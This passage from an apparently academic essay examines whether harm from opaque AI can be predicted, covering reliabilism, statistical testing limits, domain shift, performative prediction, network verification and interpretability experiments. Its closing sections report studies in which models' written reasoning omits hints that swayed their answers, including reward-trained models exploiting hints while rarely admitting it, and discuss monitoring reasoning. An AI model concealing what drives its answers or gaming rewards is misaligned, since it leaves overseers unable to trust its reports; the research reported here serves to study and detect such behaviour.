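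The argument depends most on premise 3, which makes knowledge of the mechanism the only sound basis for prediction. Many philosophers reject it.

### Trust based on a record of success

People who argue that a system can be trusted without being understood usually appeal to reliabilism, the theory, set out by the philosopher Alvin Goldman in 1979, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A pedestrian who sees a bus coming is justified in believing it is there without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computers under the name "computational reliabilism". On their account, researchers may believe the result of an opaque simulation if the simulation is a reliable process. Unlike Goldman, they also expect researchers to have reasons for thinking the process reliable.

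Durán and Formanek describe four sources of reasons to trust a program's results. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements (verification and validation). They can also compare different models of the same thing, look at a method's past successes and failures, and draw on the judgement of experts. To illustrate the comparison of models, Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other represented whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, and differed by 5–10% on how many people it would infect. Their agreement on timing gives some reason to believe that the predicted peak did not result from either model's simplifications.

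A case from cosmology shows both a strength and a limit of this approach. Creel reports that researchers on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field had missed through years of apparently successful use. Comparing outputs exposed the errors, which supports the reliabilists, but the researchers then had to examine the details of the code to make the two packages agree. Creel uses cases like this to argue that scientists should not give up on transparency just because they can't fully achieve it.

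The four sources give less reason to trust a neural network than a climate simulation. Climate scientists can check their program against the equations of physics it is based on. No equation defines a good borrower, so the bank can verify that its software multiplies correctly but not that the network has learned the right rule. Agreement between two networks is also weaker evidence if both learned from the same past loans, because they may share a mistake. Experts can judge individual decisions but not the reasoning behind them, which they can't follow. The bank therefore has to rely mainly on tests against real outcomes and on the network's history of use.

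Medicine has long relied on the same kind of evidence. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism is unknown, as they once did with aspirin and still do with lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. Clinical trials justify the practice. London concludes that proving a medical AI system is accurate matters more than explaining how it works.

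Knowledge of a mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. This reasoning was plausible but had not been adequately tested. A trial that reported in 1989 found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

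*AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) compares opaque AI to human experts. A patient can't follow a radiologist's reasoning and is still right to rely on it, so people may sometimes rely on opaque AI too, provided that something else shows it to be trustworthy. However, the patient's trust rests partly on other radiologists, who can follow the reasoning and help to decide who may practise. Nobody can yet check a large network in this way, and Ross acknowledges that with a very complex model there may be nobody who understands what each piece of data contributes to a prediction.

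Some medical ethicists dispute the priority that London gives to accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that patients benefit from a system only if doctors interpret its outputs well, so a less accurate system that doctors understand may do more good. Hospitals could test part of this claim by comparing patients' outcomes. Blackman, in a 2025 review, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend it to every medical tool that lacks an explanation. The distinction also makes sense for predicting harm, because a doctor who examines the patient has a chance to catch a bad recommendation, which is lost if the system acts alone.

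### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Researchers can use a drug trial to predict what will happen to later patients because they recruit people like those whom doctors will treat, and because the molecule doesn't change. AI may not meet either condition. Customers find uses for a general-purpose model that its testers never tried, and developers revise their models, sometimes every few weeks. A revised model may behave very differently from the one it resembles, just as similar molecules can have very different effects. Some users also work hard to write prompts that make a model misbehave, and no one can make a pill poisonous that way.

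Defenders of the comparison can reply that drug trials have gaps too, since they often leave out pregnant women and very old people, and doctors prescribe drugs for conditions that no trial covered. But in those cases doctors usually have some other knowledge to rely on. They don't know exactly how lithium steadies mood, but they do know that the kidneys remove it, so they can foresee danger for a patient with kidney disease even if the trials excluded such patients. Someone testing an opaque model often has no equivalent knowledge, and may not know whether a new brand of scanner, or a change in how nurses fill in a form, would affect its performance.

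The most serious difficulty for reliabilism as a basis for regulation is that a system's past reliability may not carry over to new situations. Durán and Formanek claim only that a process that is reliable in one situation will very probably be reliable in a similar one. They concede that a method may become unreliable when moved to a completely different domain, and they expect researchers to stop adjusting a simulation eventually. Their account therefore fits a locked model that reads one kind of scan in hospitals like those that tested it. It gives much less support for trusting a chatbot that changes often and has millions of users with different purposes. Opacity also remains a problem for people who rely on past reliability, because they need some idea of what the model responds to in order to judge whether a new situation is similar to the tested ones.

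Reliability is also only part of what a regulator needs to know. Reliabilists ask how often a process goes wrong, but risk also depends on how severe the mistakes are. A model that gives bad advice once in 10,000 conversations is very reliable by most standards. If it has a million conversations a day, it gives bad advice in 100 of them, and a regulator cannot tell from the accuracy rate whether that advice was a poor recipe or a fatal drug dose.

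*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that the people who answer for a system must assess its trustworthiness rather than assume that its results are correct. If they are to judge it by its record of performance, disclosure rules should cover that record. Durán and Formanek include failures in the record, so a company that publishes only its best test scores has not disclosed enough.

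### Evidence about the world, and the cost of being wrong

Some predictions would lack support even if the model were fully transparent. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, compares a network that detects skin cancer in photographs with one that purports to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces. Their developers used roughly the same method, and the networks are about equally opaque. But doctors already had good evidence linking the appearance of moles to cancer, while the supposed link between facial shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world "link uncertainty", and argues that it often matters more than opacity. Sullivan is mainly concerned with whether models help people understand the world, but predictions of harm need the same kind of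 evidence.

Medical researchers once built a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. It was the most accurate model they tried. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, explains why they never used it. A simpler model, which learned readable rules from the same data, included a rule that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. Their risk was low only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern and might have led hospitals to send some of the most vulnerable patients home.

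The network predicted deaths well in tests, but the tests covered patients treated in hospital, and the researchers wanted to know what would happen to patients at home. This supports Sullivan's view that the main fault lay in the link between the model and the world. Yet the researchers noticed the fault because one of their models was readable. Although opacity did not cause the error, it would have hidden it, so the case also supports those who want transparency.

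How much evidence people should demand depends on what a mistake would cost, a problem philosophers discuss under the name "inductive risk". Suppose that releasing an unsafe system would cost L, withholding a safe one would cost D, and the probability that the system is unsafe is p. Release is the better choice on average only if p × L is less than (1 − p) × D, which means that p must be less than D / (D + L). If either mistake would cost £50,000, as might be the case for a film recommender, the developer can release the system as long as the chance that it is unsafe is below 50%. For a hospital system where a dangerous release would cost £10 million and a needless delay £100,000, the chance has to be below about 1%. If the delay would also cost £10 million, because patients die waiting for a system that works, the limit returns to 50%.

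Sullivan argues that higher stakes call for more outside evidence that a model fits the world and more transparency about its inferences. The demand for evidence is easy to accept, but developers of large networks may be unable to provide the transparency, however high the stakes. A regulator then has to choose between keeping the system off the market and accepting a longer and more varied test record in place of an explanation.

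Reliabilists are right that such a record can sometimes be enough, so premise 3 is false and opacity alone does not make harm unpredictable. But when the mechanism is unknown, predictions have to rely more on test records and on evidence that later use will resemble the tests. Whether the records are sufficient is partly a mathematical question, because ruling out a rare failure can take a very large number of tests.

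## Mathematical results: how much testing and verification can show

### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a developer puts 10,000 questions to a medical chatbot and finds no dangerous answers. If each answer independently has a probability p of being dangerous, the probability of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the p that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

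The 10,000 clean tests therefore support only the claim that at most about 3 answers in 10,000 are dangerous. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 dangerous answers. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show that. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million clean tests. If one of the answers is dangerous, the developer needs about 4.7 million tests to support the same claim.

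The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble later use. A thousand rewordings of one question don't meet the first condition. The rule also assumes that someone recognises every failure. If the graders miss half of the dangerous answers at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If they never recognise one kind of dangerous answer, such as one involving a drug interaction that none of them has heard of, no number of tests can bound how often it occurs.

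### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers have long faced this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the system would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average, so a single copy on a test bench would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

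Reaching a very low failure rate can still take impractically long when developers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on an experimental program, whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one repair to 0.08% after six. On the fitted trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why progress slows down. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time.

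Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident an observer should be in a program after a period without failures. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the program, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ failure-free hours, is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. To be confident about the billion hours, an observer must start with strong evidence from outside the tests.

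The developer's reputation provides less of this than one might expect. If a firm's last eight projects all met their targets, and nothing else is known about its methods, the same kind of calculation gives the ninth a 90% chance of meeting its targets. Understanding the design can provide more, and engineers rely on that understanding when they make small changes to a proven machine, but they largely lack it for an opaque network.

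These results do not rule out every strong claim about software. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their paper in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and point out that cheap computers have made far longer simulated tests possible. They also complain that other writers wrongly credit them with proposing a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show.

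According to Littlewood and Strigini, as the number of tests grows, the main doubt shifts to the test equipment and to whatever judges the results. This matters a great deal for language models because a developer can easily send a chatbot three million prompts, but people can't carefully read three million answers. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, people still have 3,000 false alarms to check.

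Engineers can also design a system so that its software doesn't need to be as reliable. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing cannot establish the reliability that avionics requires, and asks whether the software needs to reach it. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer per 10,000 questions, and a separate safeguard blocks 99% of those answers. The public then receives only one dangerous answer per million questions. Showing this by testing the two separately takes about 30,000 tests without a failure for the chatbot and about 300 for the safeguard, while testing them together would take three million.

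This saving depends on the safeguard and the chatbot failing independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly. If the safeguard is another language model trained on similar text, it may well miss the answers the chatbot gets wrong.

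Even a sound safety case leaves some doubt, and that doubt can matter more than the failure rate the case claims. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, as claimed, while the other 10% have one on about one flight in 100. The risk for a passenger on a new type is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in a thousand. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the analysis was wrong. If the manufacturer could show that even a faulty type would have an accident on no more than one flight in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000. It would fall further as the aircraft flew safely under close monitoring.

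### Changed conditions

All of these calculations assume that the system will be used in the conditions it was tested in. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do when conditions change:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ

The distance d measures how different the cases in the two settings look, ignoring the correct answers. λ (lambda) is the lowest total error that a single model can achieve across both settings. That model must come from the same family as the one being assessed, for example all networks with the same layout.

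Suppose a lender in Leeds approves everyone whose income is above a cutoff, and this rule is wrong about 4% of applicants. The lender now wants to use it in Hull. For cutoff rules, ½d is the largest difference between the cities in the share of applicants within any one income band. If 20% of applicants in Leeds and 45% in Hull earn between £20,000 and £30,000, and no other band differs by more, ½d is 25 percentage points. If the best single cutoff for both cities is wrong about 5% of applicants in Leeds and 3% in Hull, λ is 5 + 3 = 8%. The rule's error in Hull is then at most 4 + 25 + 8 = 37%.

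The proof follows the same steps. In Leeds, the lender's rule and the best joint rule can disagree about at most 9% of applicants, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. In Hull, that limit rises by 25 percentage points to 34%. The joint rule is wrong about 3% of applicants there, so the lender's rule can be wrong about at most 37%. This is only an upper limit, and the actual figure might be 5%.

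Before release, an assessor usually knows only the first term of this bound. Estimating d requires a sample of cases from the new setting, but not their outcomes. The lender could get this sample by collecting applications in Hull, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't collect questions from people who haven't yet found a use for it.

Complex models make d harder to estimate, because they can respond to many more differences between the settings than a cutoff can. The theorem adds a margin for sampling error that grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern a family of models can fit. If the loan network from the first section had a VC dimension of 3,651, equal to its count of adjustable numbers, the bank would need about 230 million applications from each city to bring this margin below 10 percentage points.

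The last term, λ, is even harder to estimate because it depends on the correct answers in the new setting. The lender would have to know which borrowers in Hull will repay, and if it knew that, it could measure how often its rule is wrong there without the theorem. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases where people would want to transfer a model. That is often a reasonable assumption, but an assessor has to argue for it from knowledge of the subject.

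*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that without correct answers from the new setting, no method can guarantee success from a small d alone or from a small λ alone. In one example, cases are spaced evenly along a line. The old data contain only the odd-numbered points, where the correct answer is always "no", and the new data only the even-numbered points, where it is always "yes". The two sets are so closely interleaved that d is tiny, and the correct answer at each point never changes. Yet a cutoff rule that fits the old data perfectly can be wrong about nearly every new case.

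Real data are rarely this extreme, but they often have gaps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that if the old data never cover some group of cases, two possible worlds can match on everything in the data and still differ about that group. A hospital that has never scanned a child, for example, cannot tell from its data which of these worlds it is in. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* similarly concludes that when two settings share the same correct answers, guarantees still require strong prior knowledge or prohibitively large samples. *ODD* (2025) offers a way to bound a model's error in a new setting using unlabelled cases, but the impossibility results imply that any such method needs an assumption about the unseen answers.

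The theory is less useful for predicting whether large pre-trained models will succeed or fail in new settings. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) calls existing domain-adaptation theory insufficient for analysing their errors. These models often cope well with new settings, but assessors cannot calculate beforehand how well a particular model will cope with a particular setting.

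### Predictions that change their own data

Some models change the conditions in which they are used. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a lender may charge more interest to borrowers its model rates as risky, and the higher payments may push some of them into default.

Developers often respond to changed data by retraining. A tutorial at the UAI conference (2024) describes this as a loop in which developers observe the data, find the model with the lowest error on them, deploy it, and repeat with the resulting data. A model is performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data after its release has changed them, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

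Perdomo and colleagues showed when the retraining loop settles down. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the condition as ε < γ/β. The sensitivity of the data, ε, is how far they can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The other two numbers describe the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. γ sets how sharply the loss must at least curve upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how fast its slope can change when the model or the data change. Retraining therefore settles if people react mildly enough to changes in the model.

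Suppose a lender predicts a single default rate, θ, for a group of borrowers and sets their interest rate accordingly. If it predicted zero, 4% would default, and each extra point of predicted risk adds half a point, so the actual rate is 4% + 0.5θ. If the lender measures error as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, γ equals β, so retraining settles whenever ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.5. If the lender starts by predicting 4%, then 6% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 6%, and 7% default. The next rounds give 7.5% and 7.75%, and the process settles at 8%, where prediction and outcome agree.

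If each extra point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the actual default rate instead, the same lender would see default rates of 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5% in the first three rounds. The rates would keep rising until the lender changed its policy or borrowers stopped reacting in the same way.

Retraining can also settle too slowly to be very useful. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the system nears the limit, and finds that the same parameter determines whether a model can give valid guarantees about its own uncertainty. With ε at 0.5, the lender closes 99% of the gap in seven rounds. With ε at 0.95, it needs 90 rounds, which would take 90 years if the lender had to wait a year in each round to see who defaults.

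A stable model can still do harm. When the lender predicts 8%, its predictions are exactly right, but twice as many people default as would have if it had predicted zero. An auditor who only compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can shape social outcomes and still predict them rigorously. But it also shows that a predictor can meet a demanding standard of calibration (agreement between predicted and observed rates) and still have the highest possible error on the outcomes that follow its deployment.

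The convergence theorem has narrow conditions, and its guarantee disappears if any of them fails (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Large neural networks fail one of them, because their loss does not have the simple bowl shape that the theorem requires. Retraining may still settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) derives a form of stability for any learning method with low regret, meaning that over time it does almost as well as the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) applies related ideas to language models, which can degrade when repeatedly retrained on generated text.

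Before release, nobody knows ε, because measuring it requires watching how people react to at least two versions of the model. Locking the weights stops the loop but not people's first reaction to the model, so even a locked model can cause some of its own drift.

### Proving properties of a network

Mathematical proof is an alternative to testing a sample of inputs. A bank might want to prove that its loan network never refuses an applicant it would accept if their income were lower and everything else were the same. Such a proof would cover all 10²⁰ possible applications, including ones that no tester would think of.

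Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so each unit is either on or off. For any given combination of on and off units, the rest of the calculation is multiplication and addition, and the property is easy to check. But if the loan network's 100 hidden units are ReLUs, they have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

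Levy and Perl (2026) recount in *Bounding the Black Box* that the computer scientist Guy Katz and colleagues showed that verifying such properties is NP-complete. For a problem of this kind, a computer can quickly check whether a given input breaks the rule, but nobody knows a method that always finds such an input quickly if one exists. Most computer scientists believe that there is no such method.

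NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. If a unit stays on for every income in the range, for instance, a verifier can discard all the combinations in which that unit is off. Katz and colleagues verified safety properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with about 300 units, which is more than the loan network has. Levy and Perl regard networks of more than a few thousand units as out of reach for exact methods, but NP-completeness does not imply any particular ceiling. The practical limit depends on the network, the property and the range of inputs, and it rises as verifiers improve.

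Some AI systems can in principle be verified, although people sometimes cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 to claim that nobody can ever verify one. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way. The proof depends on including programs that may run forever with unlimited memory. A fixed network that reads a loan application always stops after the same number of steps. It can receive only finitely many applications, so the obstacle to checking them all is the amount of computation required, which better methods can reduce.

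Even where Rice's theorem applies, it allows proofs about particular programs. The theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, because a verifier would have to account for any program the agent might write. Developers can still limit the agent's memory, running time and permissions, and prove things about those limits.

Large language models present a more basic obstacle, because nobody knows how to write down the property to prove. In the collision-avoidance system, the inputs are distances, speeds and angles, and engineers can define a dangerous output exactly, but no one has a formula that separates dangerous medical advice from safe advice. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software in 1993: a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

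### Certificates based on sampling

Levy and Perl propose a compromise between testing and proof. A regulator would first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances that a system must tolerate, such as glare on a camera lens. The developer would then use statistical tools to show that the system meets the limit. They correctly note that the EU AI Act requires safety evidence without specifying a number. A public limit would make clear who decided what risk to accept. The tools do not need access to the weights, so an outside body could repeat the test.

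The basic tool, RoMA, takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. It runs the network on each copy and records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. If they don't, it first tries to transform them so that they do. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

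The certificate does not cover errors the network makes on undisturbed images, because gRoMA starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly and measures how often a disturbance causes an error. If the network misses 2% of pedestrians in perfect conditions, the average leaves out those images. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside the agreed range, so a braking system's certificate for glare and scratched lenses does not cover snow.

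RoMA relies on the bell curve to estimate rare failures from a modest number of samples. A statistical test can show that most of the scores fit the curve, but it provides little evidence about the extreme end, where a one-in-a-billion failure would lie. Any method that extrapolates from common behaviour to rare behaviour has this problem. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that an unsafe system could be certified as a result.

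RoMA reportedly came within 1% of the exact answer on the small collision-avoidance networks, in under 16 minutes instead of hours. When language models were given text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a bell curve, but the estimates were still close in the two cases checked against exact answers: 94.44% against a true 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%. This is good evidence that the method can measure failure rates of around 6%. The errors in these estimates are roughly a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion, so the results don't show that the method can measure rates that low.

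Yet Levy and Perl choose a limit of one in a billion for their main illustration, an automatic braking system for cars. They calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, so the margin shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. To get a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, the developer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, that would take around 73,000 years. The rule of three, adjusted for 99% confidence, would require 4.6 billion tests without a failure, which is a large number but not an absurd one. For a margin of one percentage point, Hoeffding's inequality requires only about 23,000 images, so the proposal is much more practical for modest claims.

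The illustration also mixes units, since the limit is one failure in a billion hours of operation but the tool estimates failures per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. A failure on one image may not stop the car from braking, and successive images are far from independent. Converting one rate into the other requires a model of the whole vehicle, which the certificate does not include. Levy and Perl describe the example as a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future work.

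Language models are a harder case. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. A regulator can describe a range of glare by its brightness, but would struggle to define the range of ways people might phrase a request. Statistical certification is therefore most promising for systems with one task, measurable disturbances and a limit well above one in a billion.

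A certificate also stops being valid when the developer updates the system or its operating conditions change, and someone then has to repeat the sampling. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose estimating risk continually from a system's behaviour in use. Their method infers hidden levels of risk in the data, hardware and model rather than observing harm or its probability directly, and its guarantees hold only under stated assumptions. Someone still has to decide how to measure harm and how much of it to allow.

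## Experiments on opacity: does looking inside help people predict behaviour?

A developer who relies on sampling alone may need millions of tests to rule out a rare failure. Someone who understood the system might need far fewer, because they would know where to look. To measure how much this helps, researchers show some people a model's workings, or an explanation of its decisions, and show others only its inputs and outputs. Both groups then predict what the model will do in new cases. A model is "simulatable" if people can predict its behaviour well.

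### Showing people the weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments of this kind with 3,800 people. Participants guessed what price a model would predict for each of several New York flats, then estimated the price themselves. The model was a weighted sum of either two facts about a flat (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Only some participants could see the weights, but everyone assessed the same flats.

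People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw no weights.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this price than participants who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note saying that the flat was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. Disclosure can therefore help people predict a model's output without helping them notice that the output is wrong.

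### Explaining single decisions

A neural network has too many weights for anyone to read, so developers often offer explanations of individual decisions instead. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods on 32 students with some training in computing or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the network's decisions, studied explanations of some examples, and then predicted again. Some test cases were new to them, and others were altered versions of cases the network had already decided.

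Only two improvements were statistically clear. LIME, a method that fits a simple weighted sum to the network's behaviour around one case, raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Another method, which explains a decision by pointing to the most similar stored example, raised their accuracy on altered cases by about 10 points, from 63%. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so one might easily pass the usual 5% test by luck. The stored-example method is also itself a network, so it cannot explain one that a company has already built. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them with altered cases.

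An explanation can look convincing when it has little to do with the network. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a decision, such as the outline of a bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so the map ought to change. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

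*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that this result depends partly on the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the correct label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test, so the method can be informative on some tasks. But someone looking at one plausible map can't tell whether it reflects what the network learned or only what is in the picture.

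### Features and attribution graphs

Newer tools describe the activity inside a language model as it processes text. Single units in the model are hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the model's internal activity with a much larger set of units, called sparse features, only a few of which are active at any time. A sparse autoencoder is a network that does this for the activity at one point in the model. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas, and researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it.

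An attribution graph shows how features affect one another and the model's output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. For each graph, they ran the model on one prompt, recorded which features were active, and calculated how strongly each feature promoted or suppressed the others and the next word. They then removed weak links and grouped related features by hand.

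One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph describes a stand-in model built from the features, so it gives only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. When Lindsey and colleagues tested this hypothesis by suppressing the Texas features inside Haiku and activating the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

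The prediction succeeded, and a chance association between features and words would be unlikely to produce that result. But the researchers already knew Haiku's normal answer to the prompt, and they predicted only the effect of altering the model from inside. An assessor usually wants to know how an unaltered model will respond to prompts nobody has tried, and each graph covers only one prompt.

The graphs also often fail. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It contains "error nodes", which represent activity that the features don't reproduce, and it doesn't explain how the model forms its attention patterns, which control how information moves between words.

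### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it takes no special tools, but it is useful only if the reasoning is "faithful", meaning it mentions what influenced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When rewards in further training led models to exploit hints more, their reasoning mentioned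 this less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. But the gap between the highest and lowest models was about 50 points, so an assessor can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

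Which text the assessor reads also matters. In a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the answers could also omit it because they are shorter and leave out much of the reasoning. In either case, someone who read only the answers would miss the hint's influence in most cases.

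A chain of thought may reveal dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't describe everything that happened inside the model, as Baker and colleagues argue in work cited by Young. In another study Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in its reasoning but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. On those figures, a monitor looking for harmful influences would catch many more of them than the overall rate suggests.

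### Do explanations improve predictions of language models?

The hint tests measure what an explanation leaves out, not how much it helps someone predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured that help directly for 18 language models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then each predicted its judgement of a patient who differed in only one or two respects, such as age, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers did the same with questions about income, diabetes, moral dilemmas and other subjects, using 7,000 pairs of cases in all.

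Explanations made predictions more accurate for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also divide each gain by the largest gain possible. For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 points of error, or 30%. By this measure, the gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although an assessor who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on again.

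Tools that read a model's internal activity have done less well in a similar test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, began with odd behaviours that arose in ordinary use rather than planted ones. For example, a short piece of code returned whole numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts Google's Gemma 3 27B gave a range that stopped at or near 10. An AI investigator tested whether the names "max" and "min" in the code were causing the error. When it changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

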